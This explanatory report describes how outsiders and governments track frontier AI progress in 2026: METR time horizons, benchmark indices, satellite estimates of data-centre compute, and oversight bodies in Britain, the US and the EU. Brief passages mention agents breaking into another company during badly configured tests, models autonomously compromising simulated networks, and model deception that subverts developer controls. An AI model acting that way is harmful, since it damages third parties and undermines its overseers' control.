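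5. *Fit a trend.* METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives

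80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with an *h* of 4 hours and a *β* of 1 should succeed in 80% of attempts at 1-hour tasks, 50% at 4-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 1 hour. With a *β* of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6.

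The doubling time is the number of days between two models' releases divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes. Starting from GPT-5 instead gives a doubling time of 188 days. METR's fit uses all the leading models, which makes it less erratic than an estimate from any single pair.

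METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people METR times to new hires or freelancers with no prior knowledge of the project, so a 12-hour task is one that would take such a newcomer 12 hours. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

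### What moves the line

The trend's start date matters most for anyone extrapolating. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it published doubling times for three periods. The last column shows the equivalent growth per year.

| Models released since | Old set (170 tasks) | New set (228 tasks) | Yearly growth, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
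| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Starting from 12 hours, a year of growth at these rates gives a horizon of about 44, 83 or 206 hours, or roughly one, two or five working weeks. A late start date uses the most relevant models but very few of them. It is also close to when developers found the new post-training methods behind reasoning models, so extrapolating from 2024 assumes that these methods will keep producing gains at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

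The choice of tasks also affects the trend line. On METR's new task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the line steeper although no model had changed. METR thinks the new set is better, but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity because there was no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in step 3, where its software had been penalising steep curves. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the same analysis, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was better than its real performance. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve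 shallower, so it drops below 50% only at longer task lengths. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which shrinks the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

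Outside statisticians have found further problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models of early 2024 were still within that easier range, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons since then may have been easy to achieve.

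*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with AI-written code, is more reassuring about the slope. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, which is that METR's stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks.

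### When the tests run out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and by early 2026 it had too few of the second kind. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, none takes over 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for just five of the 31. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

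METR more than doubled its number of long tasks on 29 January. Just over three months later, on 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding longer tasks to a test takes a lot of skilled work. If three people each attempted thirty 100-hour tasks, they would need 9,000 hours in total, or about five years of full-time work for one person. A 16-hour horizon that doubled every 89 days would pass 100 hours in under eight months.

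Tests that give a percentage score stop showing progress once models get close to 100%. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best models could solve only a few of its 50 problems. About fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on a corrected version. A better model can now add only two or three points, so the chart will go flat however fast AI improves. Readers could mistake that flat line for a plateau in AI, whereas the risk with METR's chart is mistaking noise for a surge.

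### The readings of November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

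People have to score such tasks by hand, which makes scoring slower and more subjective. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

Companies have another source of evidence, their own employees' work. In its November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents' success rate on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of 4 to 8 hours it rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula gives a rough idea of the horizons these figures imply, if the two groups count as 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

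| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, well within the range of METR's three trends. At 80% it hardly moved, but that estimate is much less certain because it extrapolates to tasks far shorter than those OpenAI reported on. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by Ramez Naam, argues from the slow growth at 80% that METR-style extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He is right about the level, since a horizon of 2 hours on real research is far below Opus 4.6's 12 hours on METR's tasks. Whether he is right about the rate of growth depends on which success rate matters. A 50% success rate may be good enough for work that a person will check anyway,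 but even 80% is too low for work that nobody checks. The mix of tasks may also have changed since March, and if staff now hand over harder ones, the figures understate the improvement.

### One score from many benchmarks

A tracker that combines many tests can survive when one of them fills up. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score is

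1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from a large table of scores with many gaps. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 88% on the easier one must have a capability of about 160, so the formula predicts 50% on the harder one even if nobody has tested the model on it. Old and new models don't need scores on the same benchmark to be compared, as long as enough models in between have scores on both the old and new benchmarks.

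Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Growth rates are comparable only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down, which is hard to check. The index also depends on which benchmarks people build. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics but noted that they were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

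These cautions apply to a much-discussed finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

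The estimate also depends on which models go into it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only public models, progress could have looked steady apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests, which it replaces when they become too easy. Here is what a replacement can do, with invented scores and equal weights:

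| | Easy test (dropped) | Coding | Reasoning | Hard test (added) | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 98 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 66 | 43 |
| Model Q | 96 | 54 | 51 | 20 | 67 | 42 |

Both models lose more than 20 points and swap places, though neither has changed. Something similar happened in January 2026, when version 4.0 replaced three tests and the top score fell from 73 to about 50. Scores from different versions can't go on one trend line unless someone reruns the old models on the new tests, but companies withdraw old models. METR faced the same difficulty in January, when it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models.

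### Grading forecasts against the readings

Forecasters can use trackers to check their predictions. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, she called the forecast much too conservative. She could see this quickly because she had named a number, a date and a tracker. But METR's task set could not reliably distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, and a newer set would not measure quite the same thing she had in mind.

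The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has graded its own, much more elaborate forecast. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It judged that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If a measure took eight months from publication to reach the value predicted for month five, for example, its pace was 5/8, or about 63%. At 65%, the superhuman programmer that the scenario expected in March 2027 would arrive about a year late.

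By November, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was saying that the intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, seemed likely in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts METR's Anthropic finding several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam puts real-world task lengths far behind it and falling further back. Both can be right, because the first is about the speed of research at a company and the second is about how long a task its agents can handle alone. Progress will usually be ahead of a scenario with dozens of predictions on some measures and behind it on others, so the overall grade depends on how the graders, who in this case also wrote the forecast, weight each measure.

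Forecasting sites such as Metaculus reduce this problem by setting the rule for deciding each question in advance and scoring everyone who answers. Unlike the scenario, they don't explain how one development leads to the next. The trackers are also not fully independent of one another. The AI Futures Project has relied heavily on METR's horizons, and its office is one floor above METR's, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

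| Tracker | What it measures | Who runs it | Updates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can do | METR | Irregular; skips some models | Too few long tasks, and most are tidier than real work |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability estimated from many benchmarks | Epoch AI | As new scores arrive | Arbitrary scale that depends on which benchmarks exist |
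| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Share of very hard mathematics problems solved | Epoch AI | As it tests new models | Full, so it can't rank the best models |
| Intelligence Index | Weighted average of about ten tests | Artificial Analysis | Around major releases | Scores from different versions aren't comparable |
| Success on internal research tasks | Share of employees' tasks that agents complete alone | OpenAI | September and November 2026 | The company measures itself |
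| Grading of *AI 2027* | Pace of events against a published scenario | AI Futures Project | Occasional | The forecasters grade themselves |

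## Estimating what developers do not disclose

Public trackers depend on released models and on figures that companies choose to publish. Companies usually do not disclose three important things: how much compute they used to train their models, what their unreleased models can do, and how much of their research is already done by AI. Outsiders can estimate training compute from physical evidence, because large-scale computing takes large buildings and a lot of electricity. They can use the timing of releases to guess roughly what unreleased models can do. They have almost no independent evidence of how much of the research is done by AI.

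### How far internal models run ahead

A company has a working model for some time before outsiders can test it. During that time it runs safety tests, continues post-training and waits until it has enough chips to serve customers, while its own staff can use the model. In June 2026, before selling shares to the public, SpaceX reported in its *S-1/A* that it was training Grok-5 at one of its data centres. (It had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February.) The newest model it had released was Grok-4.3, from April, so an outsider who tested Grok in June learned little about the model that the company's engineers were already building.

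A company's best internal model may be months ahead of its best released one, and this lead matters more when progress is faster. A three-month lead would make the internal model's time horizon about twice as long as the released model's on METR's trend since 2024, and 1.4 times as long on the slower trend since 2019. A six-month lead would make it four times as long on the faster trend and 1.9 times as long on the slower one. Companies rarely publish how far ahead their internal models are. METR was working inside Anthropic, so it could include the company's latest internal models in its October assessment.

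### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units with large fans, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and electrical substation. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built, but analysts need commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel to count the fans on a cooling unit.

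Air-quality permits fill some of the gaps. A developer normally has to apply for one to run backup diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, but at the largest AI data centres it increasingly covers only part of it.

The calculation relies on the fact that chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. *IT power* is the electricity that the computers themselves can draw:

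IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The next step gives the number of chips:

Chips = IT power / power per chip

Power per chip has to include each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

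At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

### Colossus 2, worked through

xAI built the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to support about 200 MW. The table converts that figure to computing speed, using about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) per chip and Epoch AI's standard multiplier of 1.74 for the rest of the equipment.

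| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.2 kW × 1.74 | 2.09 kW |
| Number of chips | 200 MW / 2.09 kW | about 96,000 |
| Peak speed | 96,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
| In H100-equivalents | Divide by the speed of one H100, an older Nvidia chip | about 242,000 |

Getting from there to the compute of a training run takes one more formula:

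Training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* here is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on useful work. If it is 35% and the run lasts 90 days, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But outsiders know neither number. The total is 0.6 × 10²⁷ with 25% and 60 days, and 2.8 × 10²⁷ with 45% and 150 days, a 4.5-fold range before allowing for any error in the number of chips. Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of the data centres it covers at 60–80% of capacity, but a chip can draw a lot of power while waiting for data, so utilisation can't be inferred from that figure alone.

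All of this assumes that one company uses the whole site for one model, which is often wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of xAI's first Memphis data centre and began using Colossus 2 the next month. An analyst who attributed both sites to Grok would have overestimated xAI's computing power and underestimated Anthropic's.

### Checking the estimates against a filing

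Colossus 2 is a rare case in which the owner later published figures for equipment that outsiders had assessed. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, a September 2025 analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou counted 119 chillers in an August image. They estimated about 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 chips. About nine months later, SpaceX disclosed that the site's first group of about 110,000 chips had drawn about 210 MW.

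The outside estimate was therefore about 5% too low on power and correct on chips, to the precision of the published figures. The cruder calculation in the table gave 96,000 chips, which is 13% too low. Epoch AI has since revised its figures for the site to match the filing, so the current figures can't be tested in the same way.

This was an easy case because Musk had posted a picture of equipment at the site in July 2025, so analysts probably didn't have to guess the type of chip. Even so, SpaceX's disclosure is easy to misread. It counted "GB200 processors", but Nvidia uses GB200 for a module that contains two chips. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 gives 1.9 kW each, which is too little for two chips that draw 1.2 kW apiece, so SpaceX must have counted single chips. A reader who took the figure as a count of modules would have overestimated the site's computing power by a factor of two, a much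 larger error than the analysts made from the satellite image.

Epoch AI's estimates matched less closely in a second comparison. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt (GW) for its two Memphis sites together at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's figures for about that time total 830 MW, or 17% less, with 490 MW for Colossus 2 and 340 MW for Colossus 1. SpaceX multiplies the number of installed chips by their rated power draw, whether or not the chips are running, so chips not yet switched on could explain the difference.

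Epoch AI reports that its cooling model's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of the available reference values. It adjusted the model to fit some of those values, so the range is a weaker guide to accuracy at new sites than it seems. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a fairer guide. For an estimate of 200 MW, that means a range of 143 to 280 MW.

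Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. An error that gave a plausible answer would be harder to catch. Small errors also matter when analysts rank sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranks Amazon's Indiana site first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

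Outsiders can't easily repeat either group's work. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method without detailing how to analyse the images.

### Other open sources

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Total computing power sold, and roughly who bought it | Where the chips are and what they run |
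| Customs records | Value and route of declared shipments | Usually the exact chip or final user; smuggled chips |
| Job advertisements | Where a company is expanding and which skills it lacks | Whether the project is large or will go ahead |
| Filings by companies and suppliers | Spending, contracts and debts, with legal penalties for false statements | Whatever the law lets a company leave out |
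| Price and speed of a released model | A rough limit on the model's size | Training compute; whether the company sells at a loss |
| Staff statements | Plans, dates and sometimes chip counts | Whether the speaker is exaggerating |
| Leaks | Details that a company meant to keep private | Whether the leak is genuine, complete or selective |

Sales figures put an upper limit on the computing power that everyone together could have. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a database that Epoch AI built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. By that count, Colossus 2 had just under 2% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the data centres on its list contained 45% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The rest is probably mostly in ordinary smaller sites,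 but it could include a secret project.

Suppliers' filings can reveal what a customer hasn't announced. Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that xAI accounted for 67%, or about 1,140 MW, of the 1,700 MW order book of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. In September 2025, when the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus 2 site could support only 200 MW, this was evidence that the company was planning for more than a gigawatt. Requests for grid connections would have been much less useful. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that Colossus 2 had no power from the local utility and that its turbines were across the state border in Mississippi.

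Companies still control much of what goes into a filing. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft gave a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two groups at Colossus 2, and that SpaceX removed the figure. Epoch AI assumes $12 million per megawatt for construction at every site. If the deleted figure covers the same costs, Epoch AI's $18.6 billion estimate for those two groups is about $4.6 billion too high.

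Outsiders can estimate a released model's maximum size from its speed, because the hardware has to read all the model's active parameters from memory for each *token* (a word or part of a word) it produces. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second and produces 100 tokens a second for one user can read at most 80 gigabytes per token, or about 80 billion parameters at one byte each. The estimate is harder to make if the company spreads the model over many chips or has a small model draft text for the large one to check.

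Leaks need the same kind of check as official claims. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript of remarks by Liang, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, about the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's chips. It compares his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data to assess what DeepSeek could realistically have done with the computing power it reportedly had. The training formula helps here because a training run can't have happened as described if it needed more operations than the chips could perform in the time.

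### Concealment and false signals

On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would reach 1.5 GW in April. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reported that Epoch AI replied two days later that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling and couldn't run 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW by May. It now records 946 MW in mid-June and projects 1.5 GW for February 2027. An analyst who used the announcement as an indication would have recorded the first gigawatt about five months early.

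Epoch AI's 350 MW was itself an upper limit, because companies install cooling before they need it. Epoch AI's revised record puts the IT power in use that month at 239 MW. It is safest to treat cooling equipment as a limit on the power a site can sustain. That limit can be used to refute an exaggerated claim, but not to establish how many chips are running.

Developers can hide capacity by spreading chips over many sites below 100 MW, which analysts often miss, or by renting chips from cloud companies under confidential contracts. They can also build data centres with less visible cooling. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI notes that one of them can hold tens of thousands of chips. This design will become harder to use as chips draw more power. Hiding a gigawatt at one site would be difficult because the heat still has to leave the site.

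Hiding the type of chip may be easier and just as effective. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. That is about 480 H100s per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2, because Epoch AI believes the site uses Huawei's less efficient chips. If it secretly used the newest Nvidia chips, the same buildings and chillers could support about two and a half times as much computing power.

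### What open sources cannot reach

It is hard to tell from images and filings how a company divides its computing power between training, experiments and customers. A drone with a thermal camera can help establish that a building is running, but training models and serving chatbot users both produce heat, so heat alone doesn't show which is happening. Sometimes it is unclear even which organization uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the site's user but marks the entry "speculative".

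Outsiders also cannot measure how efficiently a company trains its models, so even a perfect count of chips would not have predicted GPT-5's abilities. They can learn what an unreleased model can do only if the company publishes test results, gives outside testers access, or suffers a leak.

Outsiders have the least evidence about how much of a company's research AI systems do. Hiring might slow because AI is doing more of the work, or because money is short. Staff might describe how their work has changed, but only for the teams they know. The records needed to answer the question, such as which experiments agents started and who approved them, are on the company's computers, and outsiders can see them only if the company shares them voluntarily or a law requires it to.

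## Monitoring by governments and international bodies

Governments can learn things about AI companies that satellite images and permits don't show, but often only if the companies agree. The British and American testing bodies need the companies' consent, while California and the European Union can require companies to disclose information. International bodies mostly work from published research and news.

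| Body | What it sees | By what right | How often it reports, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, often before release | Companies' consent | Irregularly, to ministers, the cyber security agency and the public |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that companies share | Companies' consent | To the White House; it has stopped publishing research |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risks from companies' internal use of models | State law (SB 53) | Yearly anonymised summary for the public from 2027 |
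| New York state | Incident reports | State law (RAISE Act), from January 2027 | Yearly |
| EU AI Office | Documents, incident reports and, if necessary, the models | AI Act | No fixed schedule; can order changes |
| EU scientific panel | Research, and information obtained through the Commission | AI Act | Alerts to the AI Office when it suspects a serious risk |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Mandate from participating governments | Yearly, with interim updates, to governments and the public |
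| UN scientific panel | Published research | UN General Assembly resolution | Yearly, to member states and the public |
| OECD incident monitor | News reports | None needed | Continuously, to the public |
| US–China channel | Whatever either government chooses to share | Agreement of September 2026 | As incidents arise, to the other government |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, covering hacking, chemistry and biology, self-replication and the safeguards against misuse. The report pools results instead of ranking named models, and it leaves out the details of dangerous tasks.

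No British law gives the institute a right to test models before release. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government was examining stronger legal protections in October 2026. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

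The AI Security Institute estimates time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software. Its estimate of how fast they double was out of date within three months. The table compares the institute's figures with two outside estimates. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* derives the METR figure from METR's data, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the figures from the research firm Lyptus.

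| Estimate | Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, November 2025 | Early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Institute, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, long trend | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent trend | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The institute had called 8 months an upper bound. Part of the revision probably comes from starting the trend in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, since Lyptus's doubling time also shrinks with a later start. If a hospital needs 18 months to replace its old computers, the hacking tasks that AI can complete would become about 5 times as long in that time on the November estimate and 14 times as long on the February one.

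The February figure is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a weaker point because experts' actual working times were available for only a little over a third of them, and only six take people eight hours or more. The institute also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens for comparability, so its results understate what the models can do.

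Two models then exceeded the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The institute said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes the research behind the prime minister's statement to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The latest doubling time in the article was still the one from February, though it noted that newer models were improving faster.

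The institute also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break through in many steps. A later version of Mythos Preview solved one range that no model had solved before, so testing each model only once, before its release, would have missed the improvement.

In December the institute published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it was able to finish, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the institute had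 revised its cyber forecasts upwards throughout the year, but progress was still faster than they predicted.

The institute's missed prediction is slightly less damning than it looks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error started the models further inside the network than the institute had intended, so they solved an easier test than the one in its prediction. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and no human team was defending the network. But even the institute's staff, who had tested nearly every relevant model, could not predict which test would remain unsolved through the year.

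The results reach the public partly through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations. After Zero Energy, it urged them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems they can't monitor or patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The centre acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but the test result made it more urgent.

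The institute also warns ministers directly. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, it said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though this remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be enough for much more capable systems. Inc. Russia's account of the letter adds that governments may learn late about models that companies use internally, and that much of the evidence comes from the developers' own assessments.

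### The United States

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026, the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme for mandatory licensing. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the scheme on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing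 AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished in September.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and an auditor's findings will help outsiders only if someone shares them.

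A bill introduced on 10 November would make voluntary government access to AI models mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend this by 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a desire for AI oversight but no settled plan.

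California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is one of the few legal routes by which a government can learn about unreleased models.

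California's law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it subverts the developer's own controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company during a badly configured test, as several did in summer 2026, might therefore not count. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims.

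SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act defines partly by training compute, must report serious incidents without undue delay.

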